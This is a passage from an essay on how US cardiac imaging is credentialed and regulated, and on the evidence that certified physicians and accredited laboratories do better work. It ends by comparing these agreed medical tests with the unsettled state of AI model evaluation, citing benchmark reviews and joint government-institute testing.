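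Radiologists did much to bring the law about. Radiology Business' *MIPPA Accreditation Countdown* reports that the American College of Radiology spent two years getting the language into the Act, partly to hold cardiologists, orthopaedists and other non-radiologists to uniform standards. The college argued that Medicare should get high-quality images for its money. That argument is reasonable, but the rule also raised costs for the radiologists' competitors.

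In 2005 the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, recommended mandatory accreditation for all imaging, but Congress adopted only part of the advice and excluded ultrasound by name. The statute does not give a reason. Low volume is an unlikely one, because *Medicare Ultrasound Procedures* (2007), by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that echocardiograms were among the most common ultrasound procedures in the programme. Lobbying probably played a part. ACEP Now's *ACEP's Efforts Help Shelter Emergency Ultrasound* (2009), from the emergency physicians' college, credits the college with protecting its members' bedside scans. It also describes explosive growth in Medicare billing for advanced imaging, which suggests that Congress was mainly worried about expensive scanners.

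Echocardiographers have since asked Congress to include them in the accreditation requirement. The American Society of Echocardiography argues in its *Mandatory Accreditation Fact Sheet* (2025) that accreditation would improve care and reduce spending by preventing unnecessary scans. Medicare officials cannot make the change themselves because the exclusion is in the statute, so the society has drafted an amendment, published in its *Advanced Imaging References and Additional Information* (2025). The amendment would add echocardiography to the list of advanced methods and remove it from the ultrasound exclusion. Bedside ultrasound of other organs would stay exempt. The draft does not distinguish a quick look at the heart in an emergency department from a full echocardiogram, a distinction emergency physicians would presumably want.

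States and insurers can go further than Medicare. Minnesota's accreditation requirement, set out in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Advanced Diagnostic Imaging Services*, covers scans paid for from any source, including private insurance and patients themselves, with some exceptions. Like Medicare's, it leaves out ultrasound. CardioServ, a company that sells services to imaging laboratories, reports that in several states the regional Medicare contractor or private insurers will pay for echocardiography only if the laboratory is accredited, the sonographer is credentialed, or both. These policies change, so a practice has to look up its own.

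### What an accredited laboratory has to show

Cardiology laboratories often seek accreditation from the Intersocietal Accreditation Commission (IAC), a non-profit sponsored by medical societies. It was one of the first three accreditors that Medicare approved, along with the American College of Radiology and the Joint Commission. It runs separate programmes for echocardiography and nuclear imaging, and a laboratory that wants both accreditations has to apply for each.

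The IAC requires every laboratory to have a medical director, a licensed physician who is responsible for the quality of the work. Other physicians who interpret studies must show training or experience in the method. A board certificate is not compulsory. It is one of several accepted ways to qualify in nuclear cardiology, and physicians in echocardiography can rely on documented training or a record of practice. Accreditation can be stricter about certificates for the sonographers and technologists who make the images than for the physicians who read them. Sonographers and technologists generally need a credential from a recognised body, though new staff are allowed some time to earn it.

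A laboratory must have equipment suited to the tests it offers and keep maintenance records. Nuclear laboratories also test their cameras regularly, because an uneven detector can produce what looks like a defect in the heart. Written protocols set out which views staff should take and what a report should contain.

The IAC then reviews a small set of finished studies submitted by the laboratory, checking whether the images are adequate and whether the final reports match them. This comes closer to testing performance than a multiple-choice examination does, although reviewers cannot tell from a handful of cases how well every physician there interprets studies. The laboratory must reapply every three years and run its own quality programme in between. Its physicians re-read samples of one another's studies, compare results with other tests such as catheter studies, and check whether patients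 needed the scan.

Suppose the Ohio cardiologist from the first section puts a nuclear camera in her own office. The state must license the practice to hold radioactive material, and the practice must have an authorised user. She can fill that role herself if she qualifies through the nuclear board or by documenting her hours. Even if she holds a personal certificate, the office needs its own accreditation to collect Medicare's technical payment, and that accreditation does not authorise her to use the tracer. If she sells the practice, she keeps her certificate, and the office has to show the accreditor that her replacement is qualified.

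If she buys an ultrasound machine instead, she needs no materials licence, and the 2008 law does not apply. Unless a local payer has its own rule, her medical licence is enough for her to scan patients in her office and bill Medicare.

### Hospitals and insurers

In a hospital, she would need privileges from a committee that can set its own conditions. For echocardiography, the committee might require Level 2 training or the board certificate, a minimum number of recent studies, and a reference from someone who has watched her work. Many hospitals then have a colleague review her first cases and continue to check her results periodically. Privileging is the only one of these checks that assesses an individual physician's competence in a specific method at the place where she works.

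Hospitals can make the certificate close to compulsory, as the anaesthesiologists feared in the 1990s, but Medicare's conditions for hospitals (42 CFR 482.12) forbid them to let privileges depend solely on certification or membership of a specialty society. A hospital may require a certificate if it also weighs other evidence, such as character, experience and judgement. Certification therefore doesn't entitle a new diplomate to privileges, and a hospital may still grant them to an uncertified physician with twenty years of good results if its own rules allow it.

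Whether a hospital requires the certificate also depends on its needs. A large teaching hospital with a dozen certified readers loses little by requiring it. A rural hospital whose only cardiologist never took the examination would have to send its scans elsewhere if it did the same. Both could reasonably defend their policies, and a patient would have no easy way of knowing which one applied.

Private insurers act more like Medicare than like a hospital. They check a physician's licence and general qualifications before admitting her to their network, and some add conditions for particular scans. Their leverage is financial, and it is weaker where patients pay for themselves or the insurer has few other practices to send them to.

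### Stress testing without a board

Exercise stress testing has no widely used physician board of its own, even though it is more immediately dangerous than a standard echocardiogram. American guidelines have put the risk of a heart attack or death at up to about one in 2,500 tests. Physicians learn the test during general cardiology training, and those who add ultrasound or nuclear imaging can get a certificate in that imaging.

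The profession has competence statements instead of an examination. In 2000 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, with the main society of internal medicine physicians, advised physicians to take part in at least 50 exercise tests during training and then do at least 25 a year to keep up their skills. No board enforces these recommendations. A hospital may make the numbers binding on its own staff by including them in its privileging criteria, or it may choose others.

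Nurses, physician assistants and exercise physiologists run many treadmill tests. In 2014 the American Heart Association accepted that suitably trained staff could do this safely for most patients if a physician was close at hand. It wanted a physician in the room for patients at higher risk, such as those with a severely narrowed aortic valve. Staff must be able to recognise a dangerous heart rhythm, know when to stop the test, and begin resuscitation if necessary. Exercise physiologists and the technicians who record heart tracings can earn certificates, but whether they need one is mostly up to the employer.

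Medicare defines "supervision" more narrowly. It requires the supervisor of a stress test to be immediately available to help, though not necessarily in the room. Since 2021 nurse practitioners and physician assistants have been able to supervise where state law allows, and Medicare now accepts supervision by live video for many tests. An exercise physiologist can therefore conduct the whole test while somebody else is the supervisor for billing purposes. Medicare also has separate billing codes for supervising the test, recording the tracing and interpreting it, so a different person may do each part.

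Stress testing suggests that the riskiest procedures don't necessarily have the strictest credentials. The nuclear certificate gained legal force because the NRC already controlled the radioactive tracer and needed a way to check the people who handled it. Treadmills aren't controlled this way, so stress testing relies on payment rules, hospital policy and the presence of trained help. A certificate for AI evaluators would have similar force only if its backers could withhold something comparable from people without it, perhaps access to an unreleased model.

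The table shows the usual arrangements for adults. State law and local policy can change them, and a physician's private office has no privileging committee.

| | Echocardiogram | Nuclear perfusion scan | Exercise stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may perform it** | Usually a sonographer; any licensed physician may | Usually a nuclear technologist, under an authorised user | Trained nurse, exercise physiologist, technician or physician |
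| **Who supervises** | A physician, who need not be present for a standard scan | An authorised user for the tracer; a separate supervisor for the stress portion | For Medicare, a physician or, where state law allows, a nurse practitioner or physician assistant |
| **Who interprets** | A licensed physician; in a hospital, one with privileges | A licensed physician, who need not be an authorised user; in a hospital, one with privileges | Usually a licensed physician; in a hospital, one with privileges |
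| **Rule on people** | Hospital privileges; some payers require sonographer credentials | 10 CFR 35.290 for the tracer; hospital privileges for interpretation | Medicare supervision rules; hospital privileges, often based on competence statements |
| **Rule on the laboratory** | No national accreditation rule; some local payers require it | Radioactive materials licence; accreditation under the 2008 Medicare law outside hospitals | No separate national accreditation rule |
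| **Who enforces** | Hospitals, private insurers and regional Medicare contractors | The NRC or the state; Medicare; hospitals | Medicare and hospitals |

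## Whether certified people do better tests

A hospital that asks for a certificate expects certified physicians to do better work. That could mean they know more, perform and interpret tests more accurately, or have patients with better outcomes. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a physician may know what a leaking valve looks like and still miss one on a poor image, and an accurate report does little good if nobody acts on it.

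Certified physicians very probably know more on average than uncertified ones, since all of them have passed an examination. How much more is hard to say, because the boards don't test people who never apply, some of whom would pass. Few studies have directly compared the two groups' accuracy. Nobody appears to have given certified and uncertified American readers the same heart scans and checked their answers against a better test. The closest studies are about laboratories, and much of what they measure is paperwork.

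### Certified directors and accredited laboratories

Malhotra, Sobieraj and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the Credentials and Continuing Education of Personnel*, come closest to testing the nuclear certificate. They analysed 1,913 laboratories that applied for IAC accreditation between 2011 and 2014. The IAC approved 44% of laboratories at first review when the medical director held the nuclear board's certificate and 36% when the director did not. After adjustment for size, staffing and other differences, the odds of approval were 28% higher with a certified director (95% confidence interval 3% to 58%).

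Applicants that hired a consultant to help with the application had 94% higher odds of approval on first review. Consultants don't read the scans, so first-review approval must partly measure skill at filling in applications. Neither the director's years of experience nor having at least half of the medical staff certified made a detectable difference.

The reviewers also found fewer faults in reports from laboratories with certified directors (22% lower odds). Malhotra and colleagues also claim fewer faults in these laboratories' scanning protocols, but their figures do not support this, because the odds were 12% lower with a confidence interval that included no difference. The IAC paid for the study, which did not measure diagnostic accuracy.

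The link with better reports may also have faded. Ewing and Tilkemeier (2018) compared 1,816 laboratories that applied in 2008 or 2014, checking 18 items that every nuclear report should contain. In 2008 laboratories with at least one certified physician averaged 2.1 faults, against 2.7 for the others. By 2014 the average for all laboratories had halved to 1.2, and the two groups no longer differed detectably. Over the same period the share with a certified physician rose from 30% to 70%. The certificate may have stopped distinguishing careful laboratories once most laboratories had a certified physician. By 2014 the rules had also changed to let laboratories submit their best cases, which would hide differences in everyday work. Some of the items were clerical, such as the patient's sex and the date of the final report.

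For echocardiography, the better evidence concerns accredited laboratories. Thaden, Tsang and colleagues studied 335 patients with valve disease who had been scanned both at the researchers' institution and at an outside laboratory within six months (*Association Between Echocardiography Laboratory Accreditation and the Quality of Imaging and Reporting*, 2017). The assessors did not know which outside laboratories were accredited. Accredited laboratories recorded blood pressure in 86% of reports, compared with 39% at unaccredited ones. They also more often produced complete, usable colour Doppler images, which show blood flow through the valves (58% compared with 35%).

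The colour Doppler difference matters more than the blood pressure entries, because a reader cannot grade a leak well without good flow images. Thaden and colleagues also found that the outside laboratory's grade of the valve disease matched their own 85% of the time when the laboratory had made proper measurements, and 69% of the time when it had not. Accreditation could therefore plausibly improve diagnosis by improving measurement. But the study compared laboratories that sought accreditation with laboratories that did not, and the first group may have had better staff and machines to begin with.

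Comparing one laboratory before and after accreditation reduces that problem. *Impact of Accreditation on Quality in Echocardiograms* (2017) did this for children's heart scans at a community hospital in California, using 74 scans from before accreditation and 44 from after. It also used the same number of matched scans from an already accredited academic children's hospital as a comparison. The community hospital's studies and reports became more complete after accreditation, but image quality and diagnostic accuracy did not change significantly. With so few scans, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement, but it still counts against the American Society of Echocardiography's claim that mandatory accreditation would improve diagnostic accuracy.

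No comparable study seems to exist on whether certified readers do fewer unnecessary scans. Incomplete hospital records can also make such research difficult. *Determinants of image quality in transthoracic echocardiography* (2026) could not examine the operator's effect because its database did not consistently record who performed each scan, although sonographers with a personal credential had done most of them.

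### How much trained readers disagree

Any benefit from certification has to be detectable despite the ordinary disagreement between readings. Doctors often judge the heart's pumping by eye, either with a grade from normal to severely impaired or as an ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the main chamber pushes out with each beat. In *Defining the real-world reproducibility of visual grading of left ventricular function*, Cole, Dhutia and colleagues (2015) asked 35 regular users of echocardiography to judge 20 video clips, and showed them every clip twice without telling them.

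Readers who graded the same clip twice gave it the same grade only 68% of the time. In 18% of the repeat viewings, a reader changed a heart from normal to abnormal or the reverse. Two different readers chose the same grade about half the time. When the researchers reduced the grades to normal or abnormal, two readers agreed in 70% to 73% of cases, compared with the 50% that coin-tossing would have produced. Estimates of ejection fraction for a typical clip had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. That is enough to affect treatment, because doctors commonly use 35% as a cut-off when deciding whether a patient needs a preventive defibrillator.

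Nineteen of the 35 readers held a personal certification from an echocardiography society, which the study calls accreditation. Their ejection fraction estimates were 1.55 points closer to the group average than the other readers' estimates. Their grades were slightly closer too, but chance could explain that difference. Years of experience made no difference to either.

The credential was associated with better agreement, but the gain was small compared with the 8-point spread. Cole and colleagues suspect that training can improve judgment by eye only up to a point. The group average was also only a consensus, which can be wrong if readers share the same mistake. The readers saw a single view and usually spent less than a minute on it. A full study with measurements might show a larger benefit, or it might show more disagreement because readers could weight the views differently.

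### Defibrillators and blocked arteries

Heart procedures are easier to study than heart scans because complications are visible and registries count them. One such procedure is implanting a defibrillator, which shocks the heart when it falls into a dangerous rhythm. Electrophysiologists, cardiologists with additional training and certification in heart rhythm, are the natural specialists for this work, but other cardiologists and some surgeons also do it. *Association of Physician Certification and Outcomes among Patients Receiving an Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator* (Curtis et al., 2009) compared these groups using 111,293 implants from a national registry.

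Patients had complications in hospital after 3.5% of implants by electrophysiologists, 4.0% of those by other cardiologists and 5.8% of those by thoracic surgeons. Other cardiologists therefore had about one more complication per 200 implants than electrophysiologists. After adjustment, the risk was 11% higher with other cardiologists and 44% higher with surgeons than with electrophysiologists.

The groups differed more in their choice of device. Some patients qualify for a more complex defibrillator that also coordinates the heart's contractions. Among patients who qualified, 83% of those treated by electrophysiologists received it, compared with 76% of those treated by other cardiologists and 58% of those treated by surgeons. The complex device is harder to implant, so some physicians who chose the simpler one may have been unable to implant the complex one.

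This is probably the best evidence in cardiology for a narrow credential, but it overstates the case for the single-method boards. Electrophysiologists complete an extra fellowship as well as an examination, and the study could not separate the effects of the two. They also tend to work in larger hospitals that implant more devices. The results support specialised training more clearly than a specialised test.

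Comparing physicians who perform the same procedure comes closer to isolating the effect of certification. Interventional cardiologists open blocked arteries with a catheter, and the American Board of Internal Medicine certifies them in this specialty. *Association of Physician Certification in Interventional Cardiology With In-Hospital Outcomes* (Fiorilli, Minges and colleagues, 2015) concluded that certification alone did not strongly predict patient outcomes. The study covered 510,708 patients and 5,175 physicians, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Are There Differences in PCI Outcomes Between Certified and Non-Certified Physicians?* (2015). Among patients of uncertified physicians, the in-hospital death rate was 0.08 percentage points higher and the emergency bypass rate was 0.03 points higher.

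Jeptha Curtis, who worked on both this study and the defibrillator one, told Cardiovascular Business that certification "isn't a really strong discriminator" between good and bad operators (*Certification for interventional cardiologists does not lead to uniformly improved outcomes*). Paul Teirstein, a cardiologist who founded a rival certifying board, has pointed out that the research team included well-paid ABIM employees, but their involvement can hardly explain a result so unhelpful to ABIM.

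Practice may explain the difference between certified and uncertified operators. In *Association Between 30-Day Mortality After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention and Education and Certification*, Khatana, Fiorilli and colleagues (2018) found modestly lower death rates among certified operators in New York State, but the advantage disappeared after they adjusted for the number of procedures each operator did. That adjustment may hide some of the benefit of certification if hospitals send more patients to certified operators and operators improve with practice.

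Japanese surgery has had another narrow credential, a certificate in oesophageal surgery, since 2009. *Outcome research on esophagectomy analyzed using nationwide databases in Japan* reports that 1.7% of certified surgeons' patients died, against 2.2% of other surgeons' patients. Certified institutions also had better results than others, so the surgeon's skill is hard to separate from the hospital's. In liver and pancreatic surgery, certified surgeons' patients also died less often, but *Trends in the Outcomes of Advanced Hepatobiliary‐Pancreatic Surgery* shows that uncertified surgeons' adjusted odds of losing a patient fell by about a third between 2014 and 2020, presumably for reasons other than certification.

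### What examination scores predict

A pass-or-fail certificate doesn't distinguish someone who barely passed from someone who got the top score. Recent studies of general medicine use the scores instead, and their results are more favourable to the boards. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained hospital physicians through 455,120 Medicare admissions. Patients of physicians in the top quarter of scores were 8% less likely to die within seven days, and 9% less likely to be readmitted in that time, than patients of those in the bottom quarter. With an overall death rate of 3.5%, that is roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions. The difference in readmissions was gone by 30 days.

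The analysis compared physicians within the same hospital, which removes one of the main confounders. It also found that supervisors' ratings of these physicians at the end of training predicted none of the outcomes. This is a problem for the imaging boards, which judge practical skill largely by supervisors' letters. A written test may be a better guide to practice than it looks, or it may only look good compared with supervisors' ratings. Medical Xpress (2024) noted that some of the researchers, including the lead author, work for ABIM.

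A similar result holds for established physicians. ABIM now lets them renew their certification through a continuous assessment of up to 30 open-book questions every three months. ABIM (2025) reports on more than 4,000 hospital physicians and 260,000 admissions. Patients of physicians who scored in the top quarter had 8% fewer deaths within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter, or 4.1 fewer per 1,000 admissions. The researchers counted deaths in the two years before each physician began the assessment, so the high scorers were already doing better, and answering the questions cannot have caused the difference.

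The closest evidence on overuse of tests is an ABIM study from July 2026, which covered 7,089 general internists and 898,365 Medicare patients (HealthDay, 2026). It looked at 25 services that usually do patients little good. Over a year, 28.6% of patients whose physicians scored in the top quarter received at least one of these services, compared with 31.0% of patients whose physicians scored in the bottom quarter. Most of the difference came from a thyroid test and prostate screening in older men. The likelihood of unnecessary imaging was only 4% lower, according to ABIM. The study did not examine whether cardiologists should have accepted requests for scans.

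Reviews of the wider literature are less clear. In August 2026 ABIM publicised a review of 44 studies, covering more than a million physicians, by researchers at the University of Ottawa and the Medical Council of Canada. The review found that higher scores in licensing and certification examinations were consistently associated with better care. The council runs Canada's national licensing examination, so it also has a stake in the result.

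Studies of certificates, as opposed to scores, have long had mixed results. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, a 2013 review, describes a study of 101,251 Medicare patients with heart attacks. Board-certified physicians were more likely to give the recommended drugs, but their patients were no more likely to survive. Another heart attack study in the same review did find lower mortality. On recertification, *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*, a 2025 commentary, cites an analysis of 33 studies, of which 16 found better outcomes, 14 found no association and 3 found worse ones. According to the commentary, the studies were too weak for firm conclusions. The count also gives small, poor studies the same weight as large, careful ones.

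### Self-selection and the 1990 cut-off

Self-selection weakens nearly all of these studies. More capable or conscientious people tend to seek the certificate, so an association between certification and better results does not show that the certificate made anyone better. For example, a cardiologist who keeps up with the journals and checks her readings against catheter results is more likely than a colleague with the same training who does neither to take an optional examination, pass it, and get a job at a hospital with good equipment. Her patients may do better than her colleague's, but they would have done better even if the examination had never existed.

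A Japanese cancer study shows how hard it is to rule out other explanations for certified doctors' better results. Seguchi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of medical oncologist certification on survival outcomes in metastatic colorectal cancer*, found that patients enrolled by certified oncologists lived a median of 36.5 months, compared with 30.7 months for other patients. Yet across all the cancers in the study, both groups of doctors followed treatment guidelines equally often, in 97% of cases. The enrolling doctor might not have treated the patient, and Seguchi and colleagues treat that doctor's certificate as a proxy for the quality of the team. That is sensible, but it makes the result weaker evidence about individual competence. They estimate that an unmeasured factor associated with both certification and survival, each with a risk ratio of about 2, could explain the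 whole difference, and that a ratio of 1.14 would be enough to make the result statistically uncertain.

Self-selection matters less to a hospital that only wants to pick good physicians. If the best physicians reliably seek the certificate, it is a useful signal even if it taught them nothing. Self-selection matters a great deal to anyone who wants to make the certificate compulsory, because a certificate everyone must hold no longer identifies those who would have chosen to earn it.

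Researchers cannot easily assign certification at random, but ABIM accidentally created something similar when it changed its rules. Internists who certified before 1990 could keep their certificates for life, while those who certified from 1990 onwards had to renew every ten years. Which rule applied to an internist depended mostly on age, not on ability or enthusiasm for examinations. Two studies in the same 2014 issue of *JAMA* used this difference.

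One study, by a team that included ABIM researchers, compared Medicare patients of internists certified in 1991 with patients of those certified in 1989, before and after the 1991 internists were due to renew. Hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented rose about equally in both groups, but costs grew about 2.5% less among patients whose doctors had to renew. The other study compared 105 primary care physicians in the Veterans Affairs health system and found no significant difference on ten measures of care between those with lifetime certificates and those with expiring ones.

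Supporters of recertification could therefore cite the lower costs, while opponents could point out that neither study found better care. The first study has the stronger design because its two groups were almost the same age and it followed them over time. The second was much smaller and compared older physicians with younger ones. Both studies tested the requirement to renew rather than the original certificate, since everyone in them had passed the first examination.

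Later ABIM research again compared physicians who had chosen whether to stay certified. *ABIM research suggests that doctors who maintain board certification provide better patient care* (Hui and Shroff, 2018) summarises a study in which physicians who kept up their certification scored better on a standard set of care measures. This is weaker evidence than the 1990 cut-off provides, because physicians who let a certificate lapse may differ from the rest in many other ways.

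Heart imaging has had no such study, but one may soon be possible. The critical care certificate has a cut-off for emergency physicians who finish their residency after the end of 2026. Researchers could compare scans by those who finish just before the cut-off with scans by those who finish just after it. The sample would be small because few emergency physicians seek the certificate.

### The dispute over recertification

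Many physicians accept one examination at the start of a career and resent the later ones. *MOC patient outcomes* (Hudes 2026), a physician's attack on ABIM's "maintenance of certification", calls it one of the most time-consuming and expensive policies that doctors face. Hudes complains that recertification has never had to meet the standard of evidence required of new drugs and devices. Other critics object that physicians get credit for hours of continuing education whether or not they learn anything. They also point out that nobody has shown that physicians with lifetime certificates give worse care.

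The boards have responded partly by making renewal less of a burden. ABIM announced in late 2024 that it would drop a requirement to earn points every two years. Hudes (2026), in *Did ABIM MOC reform actually fix the problem for physicians?*, grants only that this looked like progress on paper. ABIM says that 85% of physicians due for assessment in 2026 chose the continuous assessment over the examination taken every ten years. In a survey, 95% of respondents said they had learned something from the questions, and 73% said they had changed their practice or meant to. The survey results are self-reported, and the 85% figure is weak evidence of approval because physicians had to choose one of the two options and the continuous assessment is the lighter one.

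The boards also defend recertification on its merits. ABMS's *Staying Sharp, Earning Trust, Ensuring Quality* links board certification to lower mortality and fewer hospital admissions. The studies of scores support part of this, and Hudes is too dismissive if he means that the examinations measure nothing of value. But his main complaint still holds, because a test can identify better physicians without improving any of them. The best evidence on whether compulsory renewal improves care comes from the 1990 cut-off, and it shows a modest saving and no clear gain for patients.

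The imaging boards are adopting the same kind of continuous assessment without outcome studies of their own. They could get some of the evidence from the quality checks that accredited laboratories already do. If the laboratories shared their results, a board could see whether diplomates who do well on its quizzes also read scans more accurately. Neither the echocardiography board nor the nuclear board appears to have published such a comparison.

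## What an agreed test is, and what AI evaluation lacks

Researchers can check a reading of a heart scan against a better test. Few have done this for certified readers, but a board's examination also depends on being able to make that comparison. Cardiologists can find out what was in a patient's arteries regardless of what the candidate or the examiner thinks, so a candidate's answer can be shown to be wrong.

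An agreed test in this sense has five parts:

- a defined target, the condition or ability that the test should find
- a standard procedure, so that two competent people run the test in much the same way
- a reference standard, the best available way of finding the true answer
- known error rates, which come from comparing the test with the reference standard
- an accepted reading, so that informed people draw the same conclusion from the same result

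### A stress test against an angiogram

Cardiologists mostly use stress tests to look for obstructive coronary disease, a narrowing of the heart's own arteries severe enough to restrict blood flow. Hospitals in different countries follow much the same procedure. For a nuclear scan using the drug adenosine, for example, the usual dose is 140 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute for four to six minutes. The reference standard is coronary angiography, in which a cardiologist passes a catheter to the arteries, injects dye and takes X-rays.

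Researchers measure error rates by giving the same patients both tests. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Exercise Stress Testing, Stress Echocardiography, Myocardial Scintigraphy* (Sonaglioni, Polymeropoulos and colleagues, 2025) pooled 104 studies with 16,824 patients. Nuclear scans had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 74%, and stress echocardiograms had 81% and 85%. Exercise tests without imaging had 66% and 61%, where tossing a coin would score 50% on both. All these figures may be somewhat too high, because small studies with good results seem to have been published more often than others.

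To interpret a result, a physician also needs to know how likely the disease was before the test. Suppose that 1,000 patients each have a 20% chance of the disease, based on age, sex and symptoms, and that the test has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75%.

| | Disease | No disease | Total | Chance of disease after this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive test** | 170 | 200 | 370 | 46% |
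| **Negative test** | 30 | 600 | 630 | 5% |

A physician who tells every patient with a positive result that they have blocked arteries will be wrong more than half the time. A negative result is more useful here, since it cuts the chance of blocked arteries from 20% to about 5%. If the patients had started with a 5% chance, a positive result would have raised it only to 15%. An examiner can ask for any of these calculations, and each has one right answer.

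### Where cardiologists still disagree

Studies differ on how narrow an artery must be to count as obstructed. Of the studies that Sonaglioni and colleagues pooled, 72% counted an artery as obstructed once it had lost half its width, while 22% required a loss of 70%. A positive test in a patient with a 60% narrowing is therefore correct under the first threshold and a false alarm under the second.

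Some cardiologists also measure the drop in blood pressure across a narrowing, because one that looks severe may not restrict the flow. *How should CT coronary angiography be integrated into the management of patients* reports error rates for tests judged against angiography plus this measurement. By that standard, nuclear scans have a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 79%, and stress echocardiograms have 69% and 84%. These figures come from a different set of studies, but the change of standard probably explains part of the fall in sensitivity.

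A bigger problem is that most patients with a normal stress test never have an angiogram, because their doctors have little reason to order one. Researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that it affected 31 of 33 studies of coronary diagnosis in one older review, and *Inpatient Stress Test Modality and Downstream Clinical Pathways in Troponin-Negative Patients* (2026) still lists it as a limitation.

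Cronin and Vickers (2008) show how badly verification bias can mislead, using an invented example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. In the example, 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only the people who had biopsies gives a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. Correcting for the missing biopsies changes these figures to 57% and 91%, which means the scan misses about 43% of cancers rather than 9%.

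Cronin and Vickers also discuss a real study of nuclear heart scans, in which only 13% of 14,273 patients went on to angiography. The corrected sensitivity was 65%. If the test had that sensitivity in the table's 1,000 patients, and the specificity stayed at 75%, a patient with a negative result would have a 10% chance of disease, twice what the table shows.

Guidelines change too. The 2019 European guideline allowed either CT angiography, which images the arteries without a catheter, or functional imaging, such as nuclear scans, as the first test. According to Sonaglioni and colleagues, the 2024 version particularly favours CT for patients with a 5% to 50% chance of disease, which includes everyone in the table. A question about which test to order first may therefore need a new answer after five years, even though the arithmetic stays the same.

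Cardiologists can also agree on a test result but disagree about what to do next. *Initial Invasive or Conservative Strategy for Stable Coronary Disease* (Maron, Hochman and colleagues, 2020) reports the ISCHEMIA trial, which enrolled 5,179 patients whose stress tests showed a moderate or severe shortage of blood to the heart muscle. Half received drugs and early angiography, followed by a stent or bypass surgery where feasible. The other half received drugs alone unless these failed.

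Over a median of 3.2 years, 318 patients in the first group and 352 in the second had one of the outcomes that the trial counted, mainly heart attacks and deaths from heart disease. Chance could explain the difference, which also depended partly on the definition of a heart attack during a procedure. There were 145 deaths from any cause in the first group and 144 in the second.

Longer follow-up, published in November 2026, again found no statistically significant difference in mortality. Estimated mortality at 11 years was 25.8% with early procedures and 26.9% with drugs first (EconoTimes, 2026, *Study Finds No Significant Long-Term Survival Difference in Stable Coronary Disease*). The procedures did improve quality of life for about four years in people with chest pain (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Invasive strategy no better than medical therapy alone for survival*). An older trial, COURAGE, has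 now followed veterans for up to 25 years and found that stents did not reduce deaths or heart attacks (Swain, 2026, *No clinical benefit for PCI in stable coronary artery disease*). ISCHEMIA excluded patients with the most dangerous narrowings or unbearable symptoms, so its result does not apply to them.

The nuclear board had been certifying people to read these scans for more than twenty years before the ISCHEMIA results came out. Evidently a profession can examine people on how to read a test while its members still disagree about treatment. Disputes about when an AI model is safe to release therefore do not by themselves rule out an examination for the people who test it.

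### Targets that clients help to write

The first difficulty in evaluating AI is specifying what to test, as Frontier Model Forum (2025) argues in a letter to NIST, the US government's standards and measurement agency. A program that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, so its makers can say in advance what it should do and how it might fail. A general-purpose model accepts almost any input, and nobody can list its abilities and risks beforehand with the same confidence.

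*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, from papers published between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers classed 48% of those definitions as contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

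One of their examples is benchmarks that reuse questions from a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. The organizers chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's high score is little evidence of how it handles awkward ones.

The review covers academic benchmarks but not the private tests that companies run before release. Its judgements were also somewhat subjective. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, people who build tests of harmlessness may be measuring different things, whereas cardiologists who argue over 50% and 70% narrowings are all measuring the width of an artery.

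Commercial evaluators often have to work out with each client what to test for. Rumman Chowdhury gave Fathom the example of a car-industry client that worried an AI system might distract drivers. No benchmark covered that, so her firm had to help devise a test. She added that the same product needs different criteria if the users are under 18. Shea Brown of BABL AI said that no hard standard defines sufficient testing, and that buyers struggle to compare the numbers when every firm invents its own approach.

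Criteria written this way may suit the client very well, but they are hard to base an exam on, because two good evaluators could write different criteria for the same product and an examiner would have no answer key for marking them.

### How the set-up changes a score

Government institutes have run joint evaluations to test how standardized the procedure is. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same benchmarks on one open model, Llama 3.1 405B. Their first scores on a set of primary-school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

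The teams shared their code and logs and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how long its working could be. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. All three teams could agree on what had gone wrong, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to write an examination.

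Results on a reading-comprehension benchmark were less clear-cut. The British team measured a score of 73.3, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7. No team had made a mistake, but the American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions. The British figure is arguably a better guide to casual use and the American one to what the model can do with help, so the right procedure depends on what the evaluator wants to measure.

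The institutes' third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In one part, led by the UK institute, two models tried to solve hacking puzzles (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). This time, changing the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis, while a setting that controls randomness affected one model. The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one set of runs, the better model solved about 68% of the puzzles in one collection and 11% in another, although evaluators use both collections to measure hacking skill.

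Some failures were the testers' fault. A keyword search found signs of trouble in the test environment, such as missing files or unresponsive services, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle the instructions named the wrong file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. The search was crude and most of the affected puzzles were still solvable, but Seah and colleagues accept that the scores may be too low.

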